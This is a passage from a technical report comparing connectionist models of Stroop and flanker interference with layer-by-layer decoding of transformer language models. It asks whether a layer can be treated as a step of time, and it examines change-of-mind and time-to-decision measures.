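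Two units are enough to show the effect, in a simplified version that leaves out noise and the S-shaped activation function. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be their activations, $I_1$ and $I_2$ their inputs and $\beta$ the strength with which each inhibits the other. On every cycle, the first unit changes by the rule

$$a_1(t) = a_1(t-1) + \tau\,\big[I_1 - \beta\,a_2(t-1) - a_1(t-1)\big],$$

and the second by the same rule with the subscripts exchanged. Subtracting one rule from the other gives the difference $d = a_1 - a_2$:

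$$d(t) = d(t-1) + \tau\,\big[(I_1 - I_2) - (1-\beta)\,d(t-1)\big].$$

The network reaches a fixed point, where further updates don't change its state, when the bracket is zero. The difference is then $(I_1 - I_2)/(1-\beta)$. With inputs of 0.6 and 0.4 and no inhibition, the units settle at 0.6 and 0.4. If $\beta$ is 0.5, they settle at about 0.53 and 0.13. Inhibition doubles the difference from 0.2 to 0.4 but halves the rate at which the network approaches it.

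Inhibition also makes an early lead harder to reverse. Suppose the network has settled in favour of the wrong response, and the two inputs then swap. With $\tau$ at 0.1, the correct response takes the lead on the seventh cycle without inhibition and on the fourteenth with it. If $\beta$ were greater than 1, a large enough lead would keep growing even when the inputs favoured the other response, until something outside these equations stopped it, such as the ceiling of the logistic function.

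Mutual inhibition can amplify and prolong a wrong lead, but something has to start that lead. In the flanker task, the display can start it, because SSHSS contains more letters for the wrong answer than for the right one.

### A model of the flanker task

Cohen and colleagues' 1992 article presents a flanker model that Servan-Schreiber had developed in 1990. The model reduces the display to three positions, left, centre and right, each with one letter unit for H and one for S. These six letter units excite two output units, one per response. Each position also has an attention unit, which excites the letter units in that position and is excited by them. All units of the same type (letter, output or attention) inhibit one another.

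A simulated trial begins with input to the central attention unit, which represents the participant's readiness to attend to the middle letter. When SSHSS appears, the two S units at the sides and the H unit in the centre become active. Attention supports the central H unit, but at first not enough for it to outweigh the two S units. With made-up activations of 0.5 for the central H and 0.4 for each S, the outputs would receive 0.5 in favour of H and 0.8 in favour of S.

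The central H unit and the central attention unit then strengthen each other, and the H unit increasingly suppresses the S units at the sides. If the H rises to 0.8 and each S falls to 0.2, the outputs receive 0.8 for H and 0.4 for S. The correct response now leads, although the display has not changed. Any response that crosses the threshold before this point is likely to be wrong, which explains the dip. The earliest responses are at chance because random noise produces them before the letters have had much effect.

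Cohen and colleagues sorted the simulated responses into seven 50 ms intervals and compared them with the data of Gratton and colleagues. The model reproduced the dip, the steady rise in accuracy for matching displays, the general shape of the response-time distribution and the larger number of late responses to conflicting displays. Like people, it seemed to respond at a constant difference in activation between the two responses, although its rule was only to respond once one output unit reached a fixed activation. Mutual inhibition explains this, because the more active one output is, the less active the other can be.

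The fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because the modellers set the weights by hand and adjusted several other values, including the threshold and the length of the preparation period. They point out that the data tightly constrained these choices, since one set of values had to fit the mean times, the error rates and both curves over all seven intervals. An older explanation of the dip, by Coles and colleagues in 1985, is that a fast process identifies the letters regardless of position and a slower one links them to positions. The simulation shows that the dip does not require two processes, but people might still have two.

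The main change from the 1990 cascade is that selection itself takes time. Attention was fully in place before the stimulus appeared in the Stroop model, whereas in the flanker model it also begins early but becomes strong enough only by interacting with the letters. Cohen and colleagues think the two-way excitation may not be essential for this result and that the key feature is inhibition between alternatives.

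### Conflict as energy

Cohen and Huston applied the same principles to the Stroop task in 1994. Their network has the two pathways and the task-demand units of the 1990 model, but colour and word units exchange excitation with the response units, and units within each layer inhibit one another. At the start of a trial, one task unit becomes active while the program suppresses the response units. The program then presents the stimulus and stops suppressing the response units. The model reproduces the basic Stroop effects.

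Botvinick and colleagues used this network and the flanker model to test an idea about the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. They proposed that it detects conflict, which they define as the simultaneous activation of incompatible responses, and signals a need for more control. To measure conflict they borrowed a quantity from the physicist John Hopfield's work on neural networks, the energy

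$$E = -\sum_i \sum_j a_i\,a_j\,w_{ij},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection between units $i$ and $j$. The weights between competing responses are negative, so the energy is positive when both are active. Blais, Robidoux and colleagues, in *Item-Specific Adaptation and the Conflict-Monitoring Hypothesis*, point out that this sum includes every pair twice. They set each weight to −1 and count each pair once, which for two responses leaves the product $E = a_1 a_2$.

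If one response has an activation of 0.9 and the other 0, the energy is 0 because only one response is active. At 0.9 and 0.1 the energy is 0.09, and at 0.5 and 0.5 it is 0.25. The settled activations of the 1990 model give 0.63 × 0.37 = 0.23 for GREEN in red ink, 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.19 for plain red and 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.15 for RED in red ink. This ranking agrees with brain-imaging studies, which found more activity in the anterior cingulate with conflicting words than with neutral or congruent ones.

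In the simulations by Botvinick and colleagues, the energy at first rose quickly in all three Stroop conditions because both responses were recovering from initial inhibition. After that, it was highest for conflicting stimuli. Weakening the colour-naming unit raised the energy's peak further, which suggested that the anterior cingulate should respond most to conflict when people are least focused on the colours. Carter and colleagues tested this prediction in 2000 by varying how often conflicting words appeared. People responded to these words faster when they were frequent, a sign of closer focus on the colours. The anterior cingulate was more active when the words were rare.

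However, energy doesn't show which response is ahead. It is calculated by multiplying the two activations, so it is 0.23 whether "red" is at 0.63 and "green" at 0.37 or the reverse. High energy shows that both responses are active, but a brain signal that tracks it can't show that the wrong response was ever ahead.

The energy measure is more informative when the response is known. In the flanker model, energy was higher and lasted longer on error trials than on correct ones. Botvinick and colleagues relate this to the error-related negativity, a brain potential that appears around the time of a mistake and probably originates in the anterior cingulate. They suggest that the display keeps activating the right response while the person carries out the wrong one, so both are active at once. When people in one experiment had to wait two seconds before responding, their errors produced no such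 potential. On this account, the competition would have ended by then.

### More colours, slower naming

In 1998, Kanne, Balota, Spieler and Faust criticised how the 1990 model behaved with more than two colours. When they increased the number of colours and words from two to four, people's colour naming slowed more than their reading. In their simulations, the model produced the opposite pattern.

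Cohen, Usher and McClelland (1998) replied in *A PDP Approach to Set Size Effects Within the Stroop Task* that these simulations had left out part of the theory. On the 1990 account, attended units should have a resting activation of 0.5, where the logistic curve is steepest. Output units do this automatically when there are two responses, because excitation and inhibition balance, but not when there are more. The critics had not corrected for this imbalance. They had also mostly trained a separate network for each number of colours, whereas a person presumably has one network and directs attention to part of it.

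Cohen and colleagues used the critics' weights for four colours. They adjusted the biases so that the relevant outputs rested at 0.5, and they strengthened the effect of attention to the task. The table gives the mean number of cycles before a response.

| Task | Number of colours | Congruent | Neutral | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour naming | 2 | 28.6 | 32.5 | 41.3 |
| Colour naming | 4 | 31.8 | 37.4 | 46.3 |
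| Word reading | 2 | 23.4 | 24.2 | 24.3 |
| Word reading | 4 | 26.3 | 27.2 | 27.5 |

In the neutral condition, colour naming now slows more than reading, by 4.9 cycles compared with 3.0. At 12.6 ms per cycle, the value that best fits the human times, these are about 62 ms and 38 ms. The simulation accounts for 91 per cent of the variance in the human times across all conditions. However, colour naming still slows less than it does in people, reading may slow too much, and congruent words help too much. The reply therefore weakens the claim that the model must fail here, but does not show that the model succeeds.

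It also concedes a more basic limitation of the 1990 model. Inhibition runs forward from one level to the next, which can cancel support for the correct answer when several possibilities are partly active. Suppose a smudged three-letter word could begin with R or P, continue with E or F and end with D or B. RED is the only word that fits in all three positions. But if R excites the unit for RED as much as P inhibits it, and likewise for the other letters, the unit receives no net input. If connections between levels are excitatory and inhibition acts only within each level, RED receives the most support and suppresses its competitors.

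Cohen and colleagues used forward inhibition partly because the learning methods available at the time worked only for networks of that kind. The recurrent Stroop and flanker models avoid the problem, but their weights are set by hand. They explain how responses compete during a trial, but not how practice makes one habit stronger than another, which was the 1990 model's main achievement.

### When the word comes first

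A second objection concerns timing and also applies to the settling models. In Glaser and Glaser's experiment, a conflicting word delayed colour naming by 72 ms when it appeared with the colour, 45 ms when it appeared 100 ms earlier and 25 ms when it appeared 400 ms earlier. The model in the 1990 paper does not reproduce this decline, which the paper attributed to habituation.

Roelofs tested this suggestion in *Goal-Referenced Selection of Verbal Action* (2003). Twenty-four Dutch speakers named patches of red, green and blue while a word or a row of Xs appeared either at the same time or 400 ms earlier. They saw each type of stimulus 30 times at each delay. Conflicting words slowed them by 91 ms when the word and color appeared together and by 27 ms when the word came first. If habituation had reduced the interference from early words, that interference should have started near the roughly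 150 ms that the model predicts and fallen with repetition. Instead, it stayed roughly constant throughout.

This rules out habituation that builds up from trial to trial, but not fading that happens within each trial, during the 400 ms when only the word is on the screen. Such fading could occur in full on the first trial, and comparing early and late repetitions would then not detect it. As Roelofs notes, the proponents of habituation never specified how it would work, so the experiment could test only one version of it.

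Two settling models predict that interference stays constant when the word appears well before the colour, but in people it shrinks as this lead grows. The units in a 1990 model by Phaf, Van der Heijden and Hudson also excite and inhibit one another in both directions. An early word brings the network into a stable state that favours the word's response, and the colour then has to move it out of that state. Because the state is the same after 400 ms as after 200 ms, the delay should be the same too. Roelofs reports that the Cohen and Huston model behaves in the same way.

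He proposes a different mechanism in a model of word production called WEAVER++. Activation still spreads to both words, but a rule allows the model to select only the word for the goal, here the colour of the patch. The model selects this word faster when it has a larger share of the total activation. If the share serves as the chance of selection at each time step, activations of 4 for the right word and 1 for the wrong one give a chance of 0.8 and an average wait of 1.25 steps. If the wrong word also rises to 4, the chance falls to 0.5 and the average wait rises to 2 steps, so a very active wrong word delays the response even though the model cannot select it.

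The model reproduces the human time course only with the added assumption that people begin to anticipate a response when the word comes well before the colour. In this model, a slower response need not mean that the wrong response came close to the threshold. The wrong word could even be more active than the correct one for a time and still have no way of being chosen.

### Where the wrong response leads

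The best evidence that the wrong response can take an early lead comes from the flanker task. Fast responses to conflicting displays are less accurate than chance, so they must be biased towards the wrong answer. Muscle recordings show the wrong hand becoming active on some trials that end correctly, and corrected errors show the lead passing from the wrong response to the right one. These findings don't show that the wrong response leads on most conflicting trials.

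In the Stroop task, the responses themselves give little sign that the wrong answer was ahead at first. When word and colour appeared together in the experiment by Roelofs, people made errors on 3.8 per cent of conflict trials and 0.3 per cent of neutral ones, counting hesitations and false triggers of the microphone as well as wrong words. When people said the wrong word, that word had reached the threshold first. On the 96 per cent of conflict trials without errors, people answered more slowly, but it remains unclear whether the wrong word was ever ahead.

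Researchers usually take the timing of the P300, a brain potential, to reflect how long a person needs to evaluate a stimulus. In experiments from 1980 and 1981 that Roelofs cites, Duncan-Johnson and Kopell found the usual Stroop differences in naming times but no change in the timing of the P300. Colours that were hard to tell apart did delay it. The conflicting word therefore seems to slow the choice of a response more than the perception of the colour, but the P300 does not show which response was ahead.

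Spoken answers also share one set of muscles, so researchers cannot record the wrong response from a separate hand. Assigning each colour to a different hand would let them use the flanker methods, though the result would apply most directly to that version of the task. For spoken colour naming, the evidence establishes that people slow down on the typical conflict trial. It shows the wrong answer ahead only on the few trials where people say the wrong word or start to say it.

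## Whether a transformer layer can count as a step of time

All the simulations and human measurements described so far track interference over time, in processing cycles or milliseconds, whereas a layer trajectory tracks it over layers. Calling a late crossing a delay therefore assumes that a layer is something like a cycle. This assumption is appealing because the equations for layers and cycles are similar.

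### Two ways of updating a state

The cascade model's rule for a unit's running average can also be written as the old average plus a correction:

$$\overline{\mathrm{net}}_j(t) = \overline{\mathrm{net}}_j(t-1) + \tau\,\big[\mathrm{net}_j(t) - \overline{\mathrm{net}}_j(t-1)\big].$$

A transformer layer also adds something to the old state. With $F_\ell$ for the combined output of attention and the feed-forward network in layer $\ell$,

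$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

The important difference is that the cascade repeats one rule with one set of weights, while every transformer layer has its own weights, hence the subscript on $F$.

| | Cascade model | Ordinary transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | the same on every cycle | different in every layer |
| Stimulus | present on every cycle | enters once, before layer 1 |
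| Number of updates | as many as the response needs | the number of layers |
| End of processing | an accumulator reaches the threshold | the last layer |

*Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex* (Liao and Poggio, 2016) uses standard terms for the first two rows. A system is time-invariant if its weights are the same at every step, and homogeneous if it receives input only at the start. The cascade is time-invariant but not homogeneous. Transformers are homogeneous but not time-invariant, as are residual networks, the image-recognition networks that introduced adding each block's output to its input.

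The row on the stimulus needs a qualification, because at every layer attention brings information from the rest of the prompt to the position where the model predicts the answer. But that input changes from layer to layer, whereas a cascade settles because its input stays constant.

During settling, the changes to a unit's running average get smaller. With $\tau$ at 0.1 and a constant input, each change is 0.9 times as large as the one before. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured the corresponding quantity in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the size of each layer's addition relative to the residual stream, using ten maths questions. It was fairly steady in the first half of the network and dropped sharply around the middle. It then grew again in the last few layers, which is the opposite of settling. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token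 Prediction in Large Language Models* also reports large updates near the end of other models, where they align the winning token with the output matrix.

### Residual networks as repeated refinement

Successive layers might perform much the same computation even with different weights. This idea, which comes from vision research, is the best argument for treating depth as time.

Very deep residual networks, with up to 1,202 layers, had begun to rival people at recognising objects, but the visual pathway from the retina to the inferior temporal cortex has only about half a dozen areas. Liao and Poggio suggest that repeated processing within and between these areas could make up the difference. If all the layers of a residual network share one set of weights, the network is exactly equivalent to a recurrent one, in which a single layer keeps receiving its own output, so each layer is one time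 step. When Liao and Poggio made the layers of small residual networks share weights, the networks kept most of their accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes.

They estimate that $t$ steps of their recurrent model correspond to between $20t$ and $50t$ ms in the brain. If each of the 48 layers in the largest GPT-2 counted as one step, a token would take about 1 to 2.4 seconds. This time would be the same for easy and hard prompts.

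Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, argue that layers can refine a shared result even if each has its own weights. They cite experiments by Veit and colleagues on trained networks. Removing any layer from an older kind of network raised its error on CIFAR-10 to about 90 per cent, which is chance level for ten classes. Removing a layer from a residual network usually did little harm, and reordering the layers of a 110-layer one raised the error only gradually. If every layer re-encoded its input, removing or reordering layers should leave the next layer with input it can't use.

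Greff and colleagues therefore propose that all the layers in a stage of the network estimate the same features, with each layer improving on the last estimate. If $a_i^k$ is the value of feature $i$ after layer $k$ and $A_i$ is the value it is approaching, their condition is that the error averages zero over all inputs $x$:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[a_i^k - A_i\big] = 0 .$$

They checked this on 5,000 images in a 50-layer network. The average error was close to zero in three of the four stages, and its spread shrank from block to block. Between stages, where the network changes the dimensions of its representation, they expect the features themselves to change.

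An early lead for Chicago is an error in a predictable direction, but it need not violate this condition, which concerns an average over all inputs. Predictable errors can cancel in that average. While the cascade model settles, for example, its "red" output is too low on red trials and too high on green ones, and these errors cancel over equal numbers of both. Early layers could similarly favour the familiar city on questions like the Illinois one and still satisfy the condition.

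Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, define refinement more exactly. Training reduces a network's loss $\mathcal{L}$, a measure of how wrong its output is. When block $j$ adds a small amount $F_j$ to the state $h_j$, the loss changes by approximately

$$F_j(h_j)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_j},$$

which is negative if the addition moves the state towards a better output. The measured direction was consistently of this kind, especially in the higher blocks. The lowest blocks behaved differently in two of the four architectures. They changed the state by up to twice its own size, and performance collapsed without them.

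The leading answer also changed between blocks in these image classifiers. Many images that the network narrowly misclassified after one block were classified correctly after the next. A late change of answer can therefore result from ordinary refinement, even when habit has not strengthened the earlier answer.

Jastrzębski and colleagues hold that a procedure is truly iterative only if it applies the same function each time. To test whether a trained network would still work under this condition, they ran the last block of a 110-layer network 20 extra times. The activations exploded until the researchers scaled down the block's output. With scaling, accuracy on about 51 borderline test images rose from 43 to 53 per cent, but the loss on the whole test set got worse.

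Training with shared weights from the start also went badly at first, contrary to Liao and Poggio's result. It worked better once each step had its own normalisation, the operation that keeps activations on a standard scale. The 110-layer network with shared blocks then had a test error of 6.62 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.13 per cent for an ordinary 110-layer network and 6.99 per cent for an ordinary 38-layer network with about as many weights as the shared one. Liao and Poggio had also used separate normalisation for each step. Because the normalisation differs between steps, even these networks do not quite repeat a single operation.

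### Replacing many layers with a few repeated ones

In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) tested whether a few repeated blocks could replace the distinct layers of a trained vision transformer, which processes patches of an image much as a language model processes tokens. The states after neighbouring layers fell into a few groups, with high similarity within each. Similar states don't prove similar computations, so the researchers built recurrent copies, each with a few blocks that run several times in a row, and trained them to match the original's state after every layer as well as its output.

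For DINOv2, a widely used vision model, a copy with two blocks recovered 96 per cent of the original's accuracy on a standard image-classification test, and a copy with three blocks recovered 98 per cent. In the original network, replacing a layer with another from the same group did not reduce accuracy, but replacing it with one from a different group made the model collapse. These layers are therefore close to interchangeable steps, at least within a group.

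The copies show that a recurrent network can follow nearly the same path as the original, but they don't show that the original repeats itself. *One Block, Multiple Depths* (2026) points out that they still need several distinct blocks and perform worse than the networks they approximate. *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026) goes further with a vision transformer whose steps are repetitions because it was designed to apply a single block $T$ times.

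Csordás and colleagues compared two sizes of the language model Qwen 2.5 by training linear maps from the smaller model's states to the larger model's. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads the same computation over more and smaller steps. Similarly, when $\tau$ falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the cascade follows almost the same path in about twice as many cycles.

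However, *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* finds that the stretching is uneven, both in Qwen 2.5 and in another model family. It divides the layers into three phases. The opening and closing phases have a nearly fixed number of layers, so most of the extra layers in a deeper model are in the middle phase. If the closing phase always has eight layers and Springfield overtakes Chicago halfway through it, the crossing comes at layer 20 of a 24-layer model (83 per cent of the way through) and layer 60 of a 64-layer model (94 per cent). Neither layer numbers nor percentages therefore put the two models on a common time scale.

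### One sweep through the levels

When $\tau$ is 1, the cascade model runs in a single sweep and matches a forward pass much more closely, because a transformer layer also finishes before the next one starts. In this comparison, a layer corresponds to a level of the 1990 network, and nothing in the forward pass corresponds to the network's cycles.

In that sweep, GREEN in red ink and a plain red patch both take two updates to get from the input to the output. The whole delay arises afterwards, in the accumulators that sample the output. If a language model is a cascade of this kind, its nearest equivalent to a reaction time should depend on its final output.

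For example, if a model's final log-odds are 3 in favour of the correct city, the correct and incorrect answers have 95 and 5 per cent of their combined probability. Using these shares in place of the output activations in the 1990 accumulators gives a mean step of 0.09, which reaches the threshold in about 11 cycles. With final log-odds of 1, the shares are 73 and 27 per cent, and reaching the threshold takes about 22 cycles. The last layer alone is therefore enough to predict a delay. Showing that earlier layers matter for human response times requires measures from those layers that improve on predictions from the final output, which is why Hu and colleagues use final-layer measures as a baseline.

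Csordás and colleagues tested whether harder questions shift computation to later layers, even though every question passes through the same number of layers. They used a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later computation. The score did not rise when maths problems were harder or when questions required the model to combine more facts.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) concludes that easier predictions use less depth, which looks like the opposite conclusion. Gupta and colleagues decoded four language models with a tuned lens, a logit lens with a learned correction for each layer. Function words and punctuation reached the top ranks in earlier layers than nouns and verbs did. In answers such as "New York City", the first token needed more layers than the others.

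Both results can be true, because an answer may become readable early while later layers still affect the output. Part of the early lead for function words may also come from guessing. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, more than 75 per cent of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most frequent in the language. If the final answer is "the", such a guess can match it before the network has processed much of the prompt.

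The depth score is based on only 20 examples at each level of difficulty. Csordás and colleagues also found that small models they trained from scratch on maths problems did use more layers for later steps of a calculation. The architecture therefore doesn't seem to require the fixed use of depth, which may instead come from training on general text.

### What a reaction time requires

A linking hypothesis is an assumption that connects a quantity in a model to a measurement of behaviour. Cohen and colleagues explicitly assume that reaction time is a linear function of the number of cycles before the response. Hu and colleagues make a looser connection. They compare summaries of the model's whole trajectory across layers with summaries of human behaviour, without matching particular layers to particular moments in human processing. One summary of the trajectory is the "time to decision",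 the layer from which the correct answer stays ahead until the final layer.

The layer at which a model's answer emerges can predict human response times even if a layer is not a unit of time. For instance, people may be slow to name an obscure state capital, and the model may rank the right city first only in its late layers, because the fact is rare both in people's experience and in the model's training data. Claiming that the two delays arise in the same way requires more evidence.

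A threshold model shows what more it takes. If $E(t)$ is the evidence for the leading response after $t$ steps and $\theta$ is the threshold, the response comes after

$$T = \min\{\,t : E(t) \ge \theta\,\}$$

steps. For this to be well defined, there must be a meaningful $E(t)$ at every step, and the steps must be comparable. The system must stop when it reaches the threshold, and the state at that moment must be able to produce the response. If $T$ is to show interference, a competing answer must change the evidence in a way that affects the outcome. And if $T$ is to vary as human times do, the evidence must differ between trials with the same stimulus.

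An ordinary transformer only partly meets the requirement for a readout at every step. The logit lens can decode any layer, but the result depends heavily on which decoder is used. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* found that, in two 32-billion-parameter models, the logit lens almost never detected the final token before the last phase. After layer 1, a trained decoder already ranked that token first at about 20 per cent of positions.

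Transformer layers of the same size are comparable as steps of time only in that they need about the same amount of computation. They do different jobs, as Gupta and colleagues showed with activation patching in Pythia-6.9B. The model had to answer multiple-choice questions with A, B, C or D. At one layer, they replaced its state with the state from another run, in which the task was to label a text as positive or negative. The model still answered with one of the four letters when they replaced the state at an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they did so at a late layer.

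The early layers can therefore assemble the permitted answers before the later layers choose among them. In a cascade, each extra cycle repeats the same calculation, but in a transformer, a crossing five layers later may mean that the answer depended on a different kind of calculation.

### Early exit as a stopping rule

Nothing in an ordinary forward pass corresponds to $\theta$. Hu and colleagues' time to decision doesn't, because an observer can identify it only after seeing all the later layers. At layer 25, for example, an observer can't tell whether Springfield will stay in the lead.

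Liao and Poggio also used networks without a stopping rule. They trained versions that answered after 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps, with the number fixed in advance for all images. Versions with more steps were more accurate.

Engineers have added a stopping rule called early exit to transformers to save computation. After an intermediate layer, a program computes a prediction from that layer's state. If a measure of confidence, such as the top token's probability, exceeds a set value, the program outputs that prediction and skips the remaining layers.

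In the made-up Illinois example, suppose that Chicago's share of the two cities' combined probability peaks at 88 per cent at layer 20 of 40, and that Springfield's reaches 95 per cent at the end. If the model answers once a city's share reaches 85 per cent, it answers "Chicago" by layer 20. If the threshold is 90 per cent, it continues and answers "Springfield" in one of the last layers. On a question without a strong competitor, it might give the right answer at layer 15 under either threshold.

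With early exit, conflict either lowers accuracy or increases the number of layers used, depending on the threshold. People make a similar trade between speed and accuracy, and the model's fast wrong answers resemble the fast flanker responses that are less accurate than chance. An early lead for Chicago can directly change the model's behaviour, just as an early lead for the wrong response can make a person move the wrong hand.

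However, a model's confidence at a middle layer can be misleading. About 80 per cent of the very frequent tokens that Pythia-6.9B ranked first at layer 1 were no longer ranked first at the final layer. When the task was to judge sentiment, the model on average ranked "positive" above "negative" until the last layer, regardless of the correct answer. A low confidence threshold would count such defaults as responses, though they would provide little evidence about competition between answers to a particular question.

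Stopping at an early layer also affects later tokens. At the next token, layer 30 uses what layer 29 produced at earlier positions. If processing stopped at layer 20 at one of those positions, the layer 29 state doesn't exist, and the program has to fill it in, for example by copying the last available state. A 40-layer model must still answer at layer 40 if it never reaches the threshold, so all the hardest questions have the same response time, as they would in an experiment with a strict deadline.

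Early exit answers the objection that a transformer always runs a fixed number of layers, but the layers still do different jobs. It also modifies the model, so a reaction time measured this way does not apply to the ordinary model, which always continues to the last layer. Even in the modified model, the number of layers before the exit would show interference only if conflict increased it relative to neutral questions of similar difficulty.

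### Competition without a delay

In an ordinary pass, a competing answer can reduce the correct answer's final margin, even though it can't lengthen the pass. Let $w_S$ and $w_C$ be the rows of the output matrix for Springfield and Chicago. In models whose final normalisation only rescales the state, we can fold any learned scaling into these rows and write $s_L$ for the number by which it divides. The final log-odds are then

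$$D_L = \frac{1}{s_L}\,(w_S - w_C)\cdot\Big(h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})\Big).$$

Each layer adds to Springfield's lead over Chicago or subtracts from it, and Springfield wins only if the additions outweigh the subtractions. The outputs of the 1990 model compete in the same way, with the word GREEN subtracting 0.50 from the colour's 1.04. This is interference in the broad sense, because it reduces the margin, though it adds no time.

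The sum does not show whether an early signal for Chicago changes what the later layers contribute. Mutual inhibition would require this, because the leading response has to suppress the other on the next step. Csordás and colleagues measured how strongly layers depend on one another by skipping one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B. Skipping a layer in the first half greatly changed what later layers added, while skipping one in the second half changed it little, although the second-half layers were equally important for the output.

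Late layers thus seem to make largely independent contributions. If this also holds for questions about capitals, a Chicago signal that arises late would lower the margin without slowing Springfield's rise. A signal from the first half of the layers could have a wider effect. The experiment used maths problems and removed whole layers, so it can't show which happens on the Illinois question.

### Variation between trials

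A forward pass has no equivalent of the noise in the Stroop simulation. The same prompt produces the same states every time, apart from tiny rounding differences. Randomness comes in only when a program draws a token from the final distribution. If the model gives Springfield a probability of 95 per cent and Chicago 5 per cent on the Illinois question, a hundred draws will include about five errors, but every answer will come after the same number of layers.

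In people and in the 1990 model, the noise that causes errors also makes some responses faster than others. Researchers can therefore plot accuracy against response time, as Gratton and colleagues did for the flanker task. Repeated runs of one prompt through a transformer would give only a single point on that plot, even with early exit, because the same prompt would always stop at the same layer.

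Rewording the prompt would spread the crossings over several layers, but that variation would come from changing the stimulus. A person's reaction time varies even when the same stimulus is repeated.

A model trained on text from many writers might instead represent a population. Hu and colleagues leave open whether a forward pass is more like one person's processing or an aggregate over many people. If it is an aggregate, the 88 per cent for Chicago at layer 20 could correspond to 88 people in a hundred leaning towards Chicago, without any individual being 88 per cent of the way to saying it. The layer trajectory would then resemble an average mouse path, which need not match any one person's movement.

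## What layer-by-layer decoding shows and how far to trust it

When researchers decode language models layer by layer, they find that on some questions a familiar wrong answer leads in the middle layers and the right answer overtakes it later. How often this happens depends on the model and the kind of question. The pattern is hard to interpret, because the wrong answer may lead just by being a common word, and the decoder may misrepresent the middle layers.

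### From trick questions to capital cities

In an exploratory study, *Deep and Shallow Thinking in a Single Forward Pass*, Hu and Franke (2024) gave language models cognitive reflection tasks, which are short problems with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

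Hu and Franke put statements before the problems to encourage deeper or shallower reasoning, for example by describing a personality trait or a social situation. These statements shifted the models' preferences between the right answer and the intuitive one. In logit lens readings, the intuitive answer appeared to lead in early layers even when the right answer won at the end. Hu and Franke present this evidence as suggestive. In problems like the bat-and-ball one, the digits of the wrong answer also appear in the question, so an early lead for "10" could come from copying.

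In the first experiment of their 2025 paper, Hu and colleagues turned the observation into a controlled comparison. They tested 18 open language models, three sizes from each of six families. The models ranged from GPT-2, with 124 million parameters and 12 layers, to Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters and 126 layers. All were base models, trained to continue text but not trained further as assistants. Assistant training can shift probability to tokens unrelated to the answer.

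The prompts came from five domains. Every item has a right and a wrong answer, and in "competitor" items the wrong answer is also the intuitive one. The examples below are competitor items, with an illustrative profession chosen for this report.

| Domain | What the model has to complete | Right answer | Competing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, recall | The capital of Illinois is | Springfield | Chicago |
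| Capitals, recognition | the same, after a sentence that offers both cities | Springfield | Chicago |
| Animal categories | A whale is a type of | mammal | fish |
| Gender bias | The nurse is somebody's grandfather. The nurse is a | man | woman |
| Syllogisms | a verdict on an argument whose validity conflicts with common beliefs | valid or invalid | the other label |

The capitals include 42 items with a salient competitor and 20 without. The animals include 6 atypical members of their category, such as the whale, and 13 typical ones, such as the salmon. In the recognition task, Hu and colleagues averaged over both orders of the two cities so that neither had the advantage of being closer to the blank.

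### Two numbers from one trajectory

To compare thousands of layer trajectories, Hu and colleagues reduced each one to two numbers. The first is a change-of-mind score. With $m$ for the lowest value that the log-odds $D_\ell$ take in any layer, the score is

$$\mathrm{CoM} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } m \ge 0,\\ \min(0, D_L) - m & \text{if } m < 0. \end{cases}$$

The score is zero if the wrong answer never leads. If the wrong answer leads at some layer but the right one wins, the score is the wrong answer's largest lead.

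The second number is the time to decision, the layer from which the right answer stays ahead:

$$\mathrm{TTD} = \min\{\ell^* : D_\ell \ge 0 \text{ for all } \ell \ge \ell^*\}.$$

If the right answer is behind at the last layer, the time to decision is $L$, the number of layers. The paper's formula has a maximum where this one has a minimum. Taken literally, it would give $L$ for every trajectory, because the last layer always meets the condition when the right answer wins. The reported values differ between models and conditions, so the analysis must have used the earliest layer that meets the condition, as the paper's description of the measure implies.

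Three made-up trajectories for a six-layer model show how the numbers behave.

| Trajectory | $D_1$ to $D_6$ | Change-of-mind score | Time to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer overtakes | −0.2, −1.5, −2.0, −0.5, +0.8, +1.6 | 2.0 | 5 |
| The wrong answer leads throughout | −2.0, −1.8, −1.5, −1.1, −0.8, −0.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| The wrong answer leads in one layer | +0.2, −2.0, +0.3, +0.7, +1.2, +1.6 | 2.0 | 3 |

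In the first trajectory, the lowest value is −2.0 and the final value is positive, so the score is 0 − (−2.0) = 2.0. The right answer takes the lead at layer 5 and keeps it, which is the pattern the measure's name describes.

The second trajectory has a score of −0.5 − (−2.0) = 1.5, although the wrong answer stays in the lead and its lead only shrinks. A positive score therefore does not establish that a model switched answers unless the final value is also positive.

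In the third trajectory, a single-layer dip produces the same score as a four-layer lead. This makes the score sensitive to decoding errors, especially in deep models. If the values in different layers were independent noise around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest of 12 would average about −1.6, the lowest of 40 about −2.2 and the lowest of 126 about −2.6. The real effect is probably smaller because neighbouring layers are not independent. It should cancel in comparisons between two conditions in the same model, but it could distort comparisons between models of different depths.

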